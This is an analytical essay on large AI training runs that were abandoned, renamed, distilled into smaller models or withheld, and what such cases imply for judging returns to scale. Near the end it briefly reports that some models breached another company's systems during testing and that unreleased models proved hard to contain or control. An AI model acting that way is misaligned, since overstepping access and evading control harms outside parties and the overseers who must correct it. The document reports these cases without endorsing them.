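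Behemoth's size may still have added to its problems. Meta wrote that it had to overhaul its post-training for a model this large. It discarded 95% of the example answers it had collected for fine-tuning, compared with about 50% for the smaller models, and rebuilt its software for reinforcement learning. A more skilful team might have avoided these problems, so they are weak evidence about what scale can achieve when training works. They matter more to a company budgeting for its next large run, because each increase in size can break methods that worked before.

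A comparison between Behemoth and Maverick, another Llama 4 model, would have helped outsiders most. If the two trained on similar amounts of data, Behemoth used about 17 times as much compute, with a broadly similar recipe. Outsiders rarely get such a comparison at this scale. However, the performance gap between the two would have understated the return to scale, because Maverick learned partly from Behemoth and was therefore better than its own training compute would suggest.

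### What a list of known cases leaves out

| | Arrakis (OpenAI) | Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Undisclosed; meant to match GPT-4 | Nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion active; roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Dropped | By mid-2023 | By August 2025 |
| Reported reason | Less efficient or less capable than expected | Too little improvement over earlier models |
| Evidence that it existed | Anonymous sources | Company statement |
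| Evidence that the developer dropped it | Anonymous sources, one newsroom | Anonymous sources, and no release since |
| Evidence for the technical cause | None | Outside inference |

Outsiders know Behemoth's size because Meta announced the model before finishing it. This helped promote Scout and Maverick, which were supposed to have benefited from such a powerful teacher model. If Meta had waited until it was satisfied with Behemoth, the public record of Llama 4 might include only the two smaller models and perhaps a rumour of a third. Meta's subsequent embarrassment gives other companies a reason to keep quiet about a model until they are sure of it.

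If a company doesn't announce that it abandoned a run, the public finds out only through a leak. A leak about Arrakis was more likely because its developer was famous and a large partner was waiting for the model. When a less closely watched company cancels a run after two weeks, fewer people know about it and fewer are disappointed, so a leak is less likely. The table contains no runs from xAI, DeepSeek, Google, Amazon or Microsoft, but this is not evidence that those companies have never abandoned one.

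For the same reason, nobody can calculate a failure rate from these two cases. Neither accounts for any of the R&D compute that OpenAI used outside its final runs in 2024.

Responding to the July 2025 report, a Meta spokesperson confirmed in general terms that the company has other unreleased models, saying, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically." It is unclear from the statement how many of these models were large, or whether Meta was unhappy with them.

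Finding out about abandoned runs may also be getting harder. CNBC reported that TBD Lab, the unit Wang leads within Meta Superintelligence Labs, operated like a separate startup and that its members weren't on the company's internal social network. Reporters still learned about Avocado's delays, but many people were waiting for that model. If the lab cancelled a model that nobody outside it was expecting, reporters would have no missed deadline to ask about.

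## Runs released under another name or in a smaller form

A company disappointed with a model can still release it under a more modest name, as OpenAI did when Orion, reportedly its planned GPT-5, became GPT-4.5. It can also use the model to train a smaller one and release only that, which some analysts believe Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Opus. Renaming a model leaves its test scores public, so it mainly misleads people who measure progress by version numbers. Withholding the larger model distorts the evidence more, because the smaller one then appears to have needed far less compute than it did.

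### How a name can distort the evidence

A renamed run is one that the developer, after seeing the results, released under a different name than it had planned. Suppose five companies each train a model with ten times the compute of their last one, and the models gain 4, 6, 10, 14 and 16 points on some test. Each company gives its model a new whole version number only if the model gained at least 10 points. The three models with new whole numbers gained an average of 13.3 points, while the average for all five was 10. Anyone who compares only whole-numbered generations will overestimate the return to scale by a third.

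Under such a rule, every new generation is a big jump by definition. If the return to scale fell, companies would need more time and compute to reach the next whole-number version, but each one would still mark a big jump. Plotting scores against compute, regardless of model names, avoids this problem but requires knowing how much compute each model used.

OpenAI's model names seem to have depended on results. In a March 2024 interview, chief executive Sam Altman spoke of a "GPT-5-like model" that the company might or might not call GPT-5 (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5*). According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information (*OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*), in June 2025 OpenAI still considered none of the models it was developing strong enough for the name. It released GPT-5 two months later. The same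 sources expected a much smaller step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so OpenAI probably required less improvement for a new whole number than the earlier jumps would suggest.

### Orion before its release

The Information reported in November 2024 that OpenAI was changing its strategy because its GPT models were improving more slowly. Digital Trends' *Is AI already plateauing?* reports that, according to employees, Orion's improvement over GPT-4 was "far smaller" than GPT-4's over GPT-3. Orion was better at general language tasks such as summarising documents, but not reliably better at programming.

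OpenAI's researchers partly blamed a shortage of good training text. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* adds that the company trained Orion partly on text generated by GPT-4 and by o1, its first reasoning model. One employee saw a risk that Orion would resemble those older models.

A month later, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024) gave a longer account in the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs for Orion, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*. Each run took months and cost around half a billion dollars in computing, and each fell short of the researchers' hopes. Microsoft had expected the new model around mid-2024. OpenAI was also paying people to write new code and solve mathematics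 problems for Orion to learn from. Its executives would decide largely by gut feeling whether the model was good enough to be called GPT-5.

If OpenAI did train Orion at least twice, the public record is missing at least one result. OpenAI released a single model from the project, and nobody outside the company knows which run produced it. An earlier attempt would count as abandoned if OpenAI had meant to release that model and then started again, but not if the later run continued training the same network. Two runs at half a billion dollars each would have cost about a fifth of OpenAI's estimated R&D compute spending in 2024, so the report is financially plausible.

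The Information later reported a more specific cause, which was that changes to pretraining that had worked in smaller models stopped working as the models grew. It had earlier described Arrakis in similar terms, also citing anonymous sources. Together, the two reports make it more credible that small tests at OpenAI sometimes failed to predict the results of large runs.

### GPT-4.5's launch

On February 12, 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would next release "GPT-4.5, the model we called Orion internally" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said GPT-5 would follow as a system combining several of the company's technologies. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27. In *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors*, Kahn (2025) cites two former employees who said that OpenAI had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5, but that the model never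 showed a large enough improvement across the board.

Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, an analysis published at the launch, lists the model's prices as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. These were 30 and 15 times what OpenAI was then charging for GPT-4o, the model most customers were using. They were only 2.5 times the prices of the standard version of GPT-4 in 2023, but OpenAI and its customers had since become used to steep price cuts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) said the company might stop offering the model to outside developers because it also needed computing capacity to build future models.

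The *GPT-4.5 System Card*, which mostly covers safety tests, at first included the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model." OpenAI deleted it within hours and gave no reason. Interconnects objected that GPT-4.5 was the largest model the public had been able to test. OpenAI may have meant that the model posed no new risks, since the card also reported no significant increase in safety risk over existing models. Either way, the sentence is weak evidence about scaling. OpenAI already had reasoning models that were better at mathematics, so GPT-4.5 could be behind the frontier even if the extra compute had helped as much as anyone predicted.

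The benchmark results are more informative. The table below uses OpenAI's published scores to compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The fourth column shows the score GPT-4o would reach if the log-odds rose by 0.79, which is Mertens and colleagues' estimate of the average effect of ten times more compute.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o plus an average tenfold gain | o3-mini (high) |
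|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 58% | 15% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 72% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 18% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 91% | 81.1% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 74.4% | 83% | – |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 40% | 10.8% |
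| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 49% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 gained more than the average effect on factual questions and mathematics, about the same on science, and less on the other four tests. Its average gain in log-odds was 0.69, or 0.51 without the mathematics test, which is somewhat disappointing but far from zero.

The comparison is rough, though, because Mertens and colleagues estimated their effect on a different test and OpenAI chose which results to publish. Nobody outside OpenAI knows GPT-4o's training compute. If OpenAI trained it with more compute than GPT-4, the increase to GPT-4.5 was probably less than tenfold, and the results look better for the compute added.

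In OpenAI's own comparisons, people preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's only 57–63% of the time. Interconnects describes informal polls on writing in which most people preferred GPT-4o.

GPT-4.5's coding performance was a bigger commercial problem than its limited gains over GPT-4o. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified four months earlier, 11 points more than GPT-4.5, at a small fraction of the price. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI saw the model's weakness at coding as "a big disaster".

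### Whether the name shows that scaling failed

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* that OpenAI had every reason to release a GPT-5, so its decision to call Orion GPT-4.5 probably meant that the model had not met the expectations that scaling laws implied. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, drew the opposite conclusion, as the title of The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* indicates.

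Marcus's inference depends on how much compute a whole number normally stands for. OpenAI had historically increased training compute by around 100 times with each whole generation, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times as much as GPT-4. Since scaling laws relate improvement to multiplications of compute, the right scale is logarithmic, and a tenfold increase is half a generation:

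log 10 ÷ log 100 = 1/2

By this measure, "4.5" is the right name, and Orion's gain should be compared with about half the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The employees quoted in 2024 compared it with the whole jump, but half a step would be expected to bring a much smaller improvement.

The tenfold figure is an estimate. Interconnects guessed that GPT-4.5 had five times as many parameters as GPT-4 and twice as much data, and multiplied the two. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* suggests the same factor because OpenAI's launch post mentions new capabilities arriving "with every new order of magnitude of compute". GPT-4.5 was about a third of a generation if the true factor was 5, and about two thirds if it was 20.

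OpenAI planned to call the model GPT-5, but it is very unlikely to have planned a hundredfold increase in training compute for 2024. A full step up from GPT-4 would have required roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, and Josh You estimates that a run of that size needs at least 200,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire capacity did not reach the equivalent of 200,000 H100s until around the middle of that year. Even in early 2025, such a run would have occupied around half of the company's chips for three months.

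OpenAI may have hoped that better data and methods would make up the difference. If so, it was mostly those improvements that disappointed. It may also have expected too much from compute alone. The name fits both explanations, so it supports the former employees' account that Orion fell short of OpenAI's hopes, but it doesn't show that compute had become less useful.

A direct test of the scaling law would compare Orion's loss with a forecast made before the run. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published either figure, so Chen's "proof" is as poorly supported as Marcus's claim of failure. Chen had an obvious interest in defending the model, and Marcus had argued for years that scaling would disappoint.

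### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 broke the old pattern and very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It attributes this to a change in what post-training could achieve.

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September of that year, the reinforcement learning methods behind reasoning models made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million and $2 million. The reduction varies between benchmarks, and Epoch AI based its estimate on limited data.

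OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and used even more compute. Epoch AI gives several reasons why it probably didn't. Reinforcement learning requires many experiments, which take longer and cost more on a larger model. It also requires specially prepared training problems, and OpenAI did not yet have enough of them. OpenAI had little time, because Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding and customers had been waiting for a GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

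This explanation fits the timing and the known results, but outsiders inferred it, because OpenAI has not disclosed either model's compute. It also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

GPT-5 is a system of several models, so it can't be plotted on a chart as a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. Smaller versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit. A benchmark score for "GPT-5" may therefore belong to any of these models, each with its own training compute.

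Version numbers are especially misleading here because they can lead readers to mistake the effect of new training methods for an effect of scale. A reader who compares GPT-4 with GPT-5 sees a large improvement with far less than the usual hundredfold increase in compute, and may conclude that compute has become more valuable. GPT-5 is also better than GPT-4.5 and took less compute, so a reader who compares those two may conclude that compute no longer matters.

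### Which products share a base model

A base model is the network that comes out of pretraining. A company can turn one base model into several products by giving it different post-training, but companies rarely say which products share a base model. OpenAI reportedly built both o1 and o3 on GPT-4o. If so, an analyst who treats the three as separate pretraining runs will count the same run three times.

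Orion's later use is unclear, and none of the following accounts is confirmed. In late 2024, The Information wrote that OpenAI might sell Orion with added reasoning as part of the "o" family. Customers would then have credited reasoning with improvements that came partly from the larger base model. Interconnects said OpenAI had probably used Orion to train an updated GPT-4o and would probably use it for future reasoning models too. Some outsiders have since suspected that GPT-5.5, released in 2026, is about as large as GPT-4.5 and might reuse its pretraining.

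If any of these guesses is right, GPT-4.5's scores understate what OpenAI gained from the run. A base model can look disappointing at launch and become valuable later with better post-training. Conversely, OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.5 partly with data derived from smaller models, so some of the compute behind its performance was used for those models.

### Claude 3.5 Opus

In June 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the middle of its three model sizes, and promised the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and the larger Claude 3.5 Opus later that year, as Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reports. In October, the company released Haiku and an improved Sonnet, which it also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the name covers two models with different abilities. Many users called the second one Claude 3.6.

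Opus did not appear, and Anthropic removed the words "later this year" from its website. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the removal was a marketing decision to show only models that were available and benchmarked, according to an extract posted by Willison (2024). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast in November 2024 that the company still planned to release the model, but he would not give a date. Anthropic released later generations of Claude but never released that model.

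There are two explanations, neither with named sources. According to the summary in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, insiders told Bloomberg that Opus had not performed as well as they expected for its size and cost. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024), however, wrote in the SemiAnalysis article *Scaling Laws* that Anthropic had finished training Opus and that it "performed well". In their account, Anthropic improved the October version of Sonnet by using Opus to generate synthetic training data and help with reward modelling. Reward modelling means scoring a model's answers so that reinforcement learning can favour the better ones. Sonnet improved a great deal while costing about the same to run, which left little reason to sell Opus.

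Amodei contradicted part of this account in January 2025, when he denied rumours in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that a bigger or costlier model had played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars.

Those dates fit only the June version, because nine to twelve months before the essay was early 2024, and Anthropic must have finished the October version's additional training much later. If Amodei's denial covers only the June version, Patel and colleagues could still be right about the October model. But the rumours he was rejecting were mainly about the October model, and he was comparing DeepSeek's new model with the Sonnet that customers were then using, so a reader would naturally take his statement to cover both versions.

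Amodei had a reason to make Sonnet look self-contained, because he was arguing that American models cost less than people thought. But he was in a position to know, and he issued a flat denial under his own name, while Patel and colleagues gave no evidence that outsiders can check. His denial makes it unlikely that a larger model helped train the June version, and it should lower confidence in the claim about the October version without ruling it out.

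Amodei's denial doesn't settle whether Opus performed well. Understanding AI argues that both explanations could be true. If Opus had been dramatically better than Sonnet, Anthropic could have charged more for it, just as OpenAI was charging $200 a month for its best reasoning model. Anthropic didn't, so Opus was probably not that impressive.

This is a reasonable inference about the product, but a weaker one about scaling. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Suppose Opus 3.5 would also have cost customers five times as much as Sonnet, and that Anthropic had trained it with five times the compute. Based on the average effect that Mertens and colleagues found, the extra compute would raise a score of 50% to about 63%. Opus 3.5 could have achieved that gain, and so scaled as expected, while most customers might still have preferred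 Sonnet at a fifth of the price.

Claude 3.5 Opus is therefore hard to classify. It was an abandoned run if the insiders who spoke to Bloomberg were right, but if Patel and colleagues were right, Anthropic withheld the model and gave customers some of its abilities in a smaller form. Anthropic has never publicly confirmed that it finished training the model. Amodei wrote that AI companies sometimes use spare chips to train larger models that are "not yet ready" or need more than one attempt, but he didn't say that Opus was one of them.

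A missing large model is even weaker evidence when nobody has promised one. Google released mid-sized and small versions of Gemini 1.5 in 2024 but no successor to its largest model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It may have trained one and kept it internal to train smaller models, or it may have seen no need for one, since the mid-sized version performed about as well as 1.0 Ultra.

### Why distilled models look too efficient

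A distilled model, or student, can need little training compute of its own because much of the learning from raw data happened during its teacher's training. A chart that shows only the student's compute makes the student look more efficient than it is.

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and it scores 70% on some test. At the average return to scale found by Mertens and colleagues, a model the company trained in the ordinary way with 10²⁵ FLOP would score about 51%. The company instead uses the teacher's outputs to train a student with 10²⁵ FLOP, and the student scores 65%. Ordinary training would have needed about five times as much compute to reach that score, so an outsider who doesn't know about the teacher will conclude that the company's methods are about five times as efficient as they are. Training both models took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eleven times the compute the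 outsider would count for the student.

If the company releases both models, the outsider instead underestimates the return to scale. A tenfold increase in compute appears to raise the score from 65% to 70%, but without distillation the smaller model would have scored 51%. Comparing Behemoth with its student Maverick would have led to the same error if Meta had released both.

Epoch AI raises the question of whether a small model's training compute should include that of the larger model that generated its data. There are at least three ways to count it:

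- Adding all of the teacher's compute gives the cost of producing the student from nothing. If one teacher has five students, however, this method counts the teacher five times.
- Dividing the teacher's compute among its students avoids the double counting, but each student's figure then depends on how many others the company happened to train.
- Adding only the compute that the teacher used to generate data gives the extra cost to a company that already has a teacher. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a teacher with 500 billion active parameters would use 10²⁴ FLOP to write a trillion tokens. In the example above, that is a tenth of the student's own training compute and 1% of the teacher's.

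None of these figures would put the student on the same curve as models trained without a teacher. Estimates of the return to scale are better if they exclude distilled models, or at least compare them only with each other. Analysts can do this for Maverick because Meta disclosed its teacher, but not for models whose teachers are secret. Such teachers may account for some of the 41-fold difference in compute efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found within companies.

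## Strong models held back from release

Developers sometimes train a strong teacher model and sell only the student. They also withhold working models that seem dangerous, cost too much to run, or are worth more inside the company. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI held back models stronger than the ones they were selling. Most of the known cases were delays of weeks or months, after which the public could use the model or a comparable successor. These cases show that some unreleased models are strong, but not that most are, because companies have reasons to talk about their strong unreleased models and little reason to mention the weak ones.

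### Why a developer holds a model back

A developer that cites safety as its reason for withholding a model may fear that customers would misuse it, for example to break into computer systems, or that its own staff can't control it well enough. A weak model is rarely dangerous, so a well-founded safety concern suggests that the model is strong in at least one field.

Running a model for customers uses chips that could otherwise train the next one. A model that is expensive to run therefore has to be better to justify release, so one held back because of its running cost may be excellent or only slightly better than a cheaper model.

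A developer may also hold back a model because it is more useful for speeding up the company's own research than as a product. Selling access would tie up chips and might help competitors, who could train their models on its answers. A model kept for research may be specialised, in which case general benchmarks could understate how useful it is.

Governments sometimes restrict releases too. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6's broad release, and that a similar directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models. The companies did not choose these restrictions, so they are unlikely to have been hiding disappointing results.

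### Delay and permanent absence

A model held back from release may come out late or never. Some delay is normal. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 by late 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for months the public couldn't use the company's best model. Developers that test their models before selling them will often have a better model in-house than the one they sell. The claim that the strongest models are hidden is therefore usually true, but the reason is pre-release testing, which has little to do with scaling.

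A company may also withhold one model permanently and soon sell a different one that is just as strong. This delays the rise in the best capability on the market, but a plot of scores against compute will always lack the withheld model unless the company publishes both its score and its compute.

Developers can release a model while withholding some of its abilities. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and their *System Card* (2026) explains that the two are the same network. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but additional safeguards block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, including harmless ones. Vetted users can get Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. Outsiders who test Fable 5.1 on security tasks are therefore partly measuring its safeguards.

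### Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, but decided not to release it. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic had worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. ChatGPT started the race anyway, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Amodei thinks the decision probably gave the world a few more months. He also said it was very expensive commercially because Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI.

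Amodei was speaking more than three years later, and his account makes his company look good. The 2023 release confirms that Anthropic had a model good enough to sell, but not that the 2022 version was as good as ChatGPT, since Anthropic had several more months to improve it.

### Claude Mythos

The public first heard of Mythos in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on draft blog posts that Anthropic had left in a publicly accessible data store. One draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cybersecurity and set out a plan to give defenders early access. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to defensive security work at around 40 organisations, according to *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026).

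Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from release, but its *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic had not announced the model's size, so outsiders had no compute figure to plot those scores against.

Safety may not have been the only motive. Richard Whaling, a security researcher quoted by Nolan, shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but thought the company probably lacked the chips to offer such a large model widely. According to early estimates, participants might pay about five times as much for Mythos as for Claude Opus, though Anthropic had promised to cover the first $100 million.

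Later events give some support to the safety explanation. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that on May 28 Anthropic said it would offer models of similar ability to all customers within weeks, and credited progress on safeguards. If a shortage of chips had been the only obstacle, better safeguards would not have removed it. However, Anthropic may have found more chips or made its next model cheaper to run in the same two months.

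By June the company had released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as two configurations of a new model. Fable 5 was the version for general use, so ordinary customers got a model at Mythos Preview's level about two months after the April announcement. Mythos Preview itself will apparently never be generally available. Logan Graham of Anthropic said the company had never formally planned to release it that way, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

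In 2019, OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model for fear that people would use it to generate convincing fake text, then released it later that year. In *Claude Mythos*, a review of that model's system card, Zvi says the fear was reasonable at the time but GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. A developer can therefore sincerely believe that a model is too dangerous to release and be wrong. Zvi also calls Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially kept from all public use. This overlooks the first Claude, which Anthropic held back without announcing it, and there may be other such models.

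### Model 2

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a model called Model 2, which the company said it had no plans to release. Anthropic described it as a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller advance than that from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

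Two of Anthropic's measurements give quite different impressions of how much better Model 2 is. One is CoBench, a set of 449 real research and development problems from inside the company. Model 2 solved 62.8% of them, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%, according to 吕 (2026), *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

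If each model tried each problem once, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 3 points. Model 2's lead of 12.5 points over Mythos 5 is too large to be luck, but Mythos Preview's lead of 4.5 points could be luck. Model 2's gain is 0.51 in log-odds, about two thirds of the gain Mertens and colleagues found from ten times the compute on a different test. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute went into Model 2, so its gain could have come mostly from better data or methods.

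The other measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Model 2 is only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on this index, with a wide margin of error. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) equates this lead with about a month of ordinary progress. He suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it a full range of general skills. That would also explain why the model does so well on Anthropic's own research problems.

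Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions of models that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). An exploratory run can still produce a withheld model if the result is useful. Model 2 seems to be an example, because Anthropic's staff rely on it for everyday work.

The disclosure is weaker evidence of a hidden leap in capability. Eighteen days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and called them its "latest and most capable" models. If that comparison included internal models, the public had a better model than Model 2 within three weeks. If it covered only released models, Model 2 may have stayed ahead of public models for longer.

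Zvi suggests several plausible reasons for keeping Model 2 internal. It might be too specialised to sell, it might be too dangerous, or Anthropic might worry that it would speed up competitors. Demand may also have been a problem. According to figures 吕 cites from the payments company Ramp, Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models. Customers who were reluctant to pay for Fable 5 might not have paid more for a slightly stronger model.

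The same risk report describes Model 1, which is roughly as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't expect to use it widely even inside the company. Model 1 has attracted much less attention than Model 2, though it may be more typical of the many versions Anthropic trains and never releases.

Anthropic's account of its intentions is hard to check, because the company gave it after seeing how good Model 2 was. Any developer can say it never meant to release a model it has dropped. Graham's statement about Mythos has the same weakness. The leaked draft referred to "preparing to release" the model, though this may have meant only early access for defenders.

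### OpenAI's pause on Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. OpenAI was already tightening its security because some of its models had breached another company's systems during testing. On August 18, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards.

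OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. On September 1 it announced that a broad release was coming soon, with the strongest cybersecurity capabilities initially limited to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, as Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports. That was 16 days after the pause was announced. It is unclear when OpenAI would have released the model without the pause, but the delay was probably a matter of weeks.

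The large run that OpenAI put on hold differs from a finished model that a company withholds, because even OpenAI doesn't know the result yet. If such a postponement slows public progress, it also slows progress inside the company, at least on that project. OpenAI gave no date for resuming the run. If it never does, the run will be missing from the public record without having failed or succeeded.

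### Stronger models inside both companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late November both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release these models, which had proved difficult to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

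OpenAI and Anthropic both responded without denying that they had such models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, but they far outnumber those for Arrakis or Behemoth, and they describe two competing companies. Employees who own shares could benefit if investors believe that their company has a secret lead, but many of these employees said they feared that executives would put profit before safety, which fits poorly with that motive.

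The mathematical results are better evidence because experts can check a proof without access to the model that found it. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs. But the proofs mainly show strength in mathematics, and the companies choose which results to announce. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, a newsletter from earlier in the year, noted that OpenAI was publicising what its internal models could do while Anthropic was not, though Anthropic had started doing so by November.

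Staff at both companies have also debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Until now, most strong models known to have been held back were followed by public models of similar strength. If the companies adopt this policy, they may stop releasing such models, and outsiders will know much less about what the largest training runs achieve.

### Whether hidden models are mostly strong

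Strong models are probably a minority of unreleased models. Anthropic trains many exploratory versions, and a typical one is unlikely to beat the company's best product. Unreleased full-scale runs matter more for the evidence on scaling, but outsiders know of too few to say what share turned out well.

The known cases are a biased sample because a company can benefit from describing a strong model that it won't sell. Anthropic's restricted launch of Mythos brought the company closer to large security customers, and a computer scientist quoted by Nolan considered the launch both responsible and good for the brand. 吕 argues that Anthropic disclosed Model 2 shortly before the company's stock-market listing partly to signal to investors that Anthropic was still at the frontier.

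This explains only part of Anthropic's behavior. The risk report also disclosed safety failures and an unimpressive 1.5-point gain on the capability index, which a company interested only in hype would have left out. According to Axios, some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about danger, so they evidently didn't think his warnings were good for business.

A developer can also use danger or cost to excuse a disappointing model. Suppose a new model costs five times as much to run as the old one and scores two points higher. The company can truthfully say that the model is too expensive to offer, but only because it isn't good enough for its price. A safety excuse is riskier if the company later has to release the model, because outsiders can then test it. The first Claude and Astra reached the public, and Mythos Preview soon had a public successor, so none of them looks like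 a disguised failure. But a company would not release a disguised failure, so these cases are little reassurance about models that stay hidden.

The best evidence of a withheld model's quality is often what its developer does with it. If employees can use every model and choose the withheld one for most of their work, it is probably good. Anthropic's staff use both Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily, so a breakdown of use by task would be more informative. The developer's next model is also evidence, because a company that is pleased with a model will usually reuse its recipe. By contrast, Meta reportedly started from scratch after Behemoth.

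A developer could support a claim about cost by publishing the computing needed per answer alongside the model's scores. Claims about danger are more credible if the developer set its criteria before it saw the results. OpenAI's "Critical" level, for example, existed before Astra. But companies can change such rules. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development in February 2026, and Zvi expects developers to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

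Internal documents would be the best evidence of a company's intent. A release plan written before training would show whether the company ever meant the model to be a product, and test results from the weeks before the decision not to release it would show whether it had fallen short of expectations. Outside evaluators could examine both if the company let them. METR has already used Anthropic's internal data to assess how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

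## Runs that fail through bugs and instability

A bug or an unstable training process can waste much of a large run's compute, so the run can disappoint even when extra compute is as useful as ever. Most of the publicly known technical causes of disappointing runs are bugs or instability. They provide little evidence about what ten times the compute achieves when training works, but they make large runs riskier and more expensive.

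A low score can mean that extra compute helped little or that a bug wasted most of it, and an outsider who sees only the score can't tell which. Suppose a company's last model scored 50% on some test, and it trains the next one with ten times the compute. At the average return to scale that Mertens and colleagues found, the new model should score about 69%. If a bug makes training only a fifth as efficient, the run is equivalent to one with twice the old compute instead of ten times, and the score rises to about 56%.

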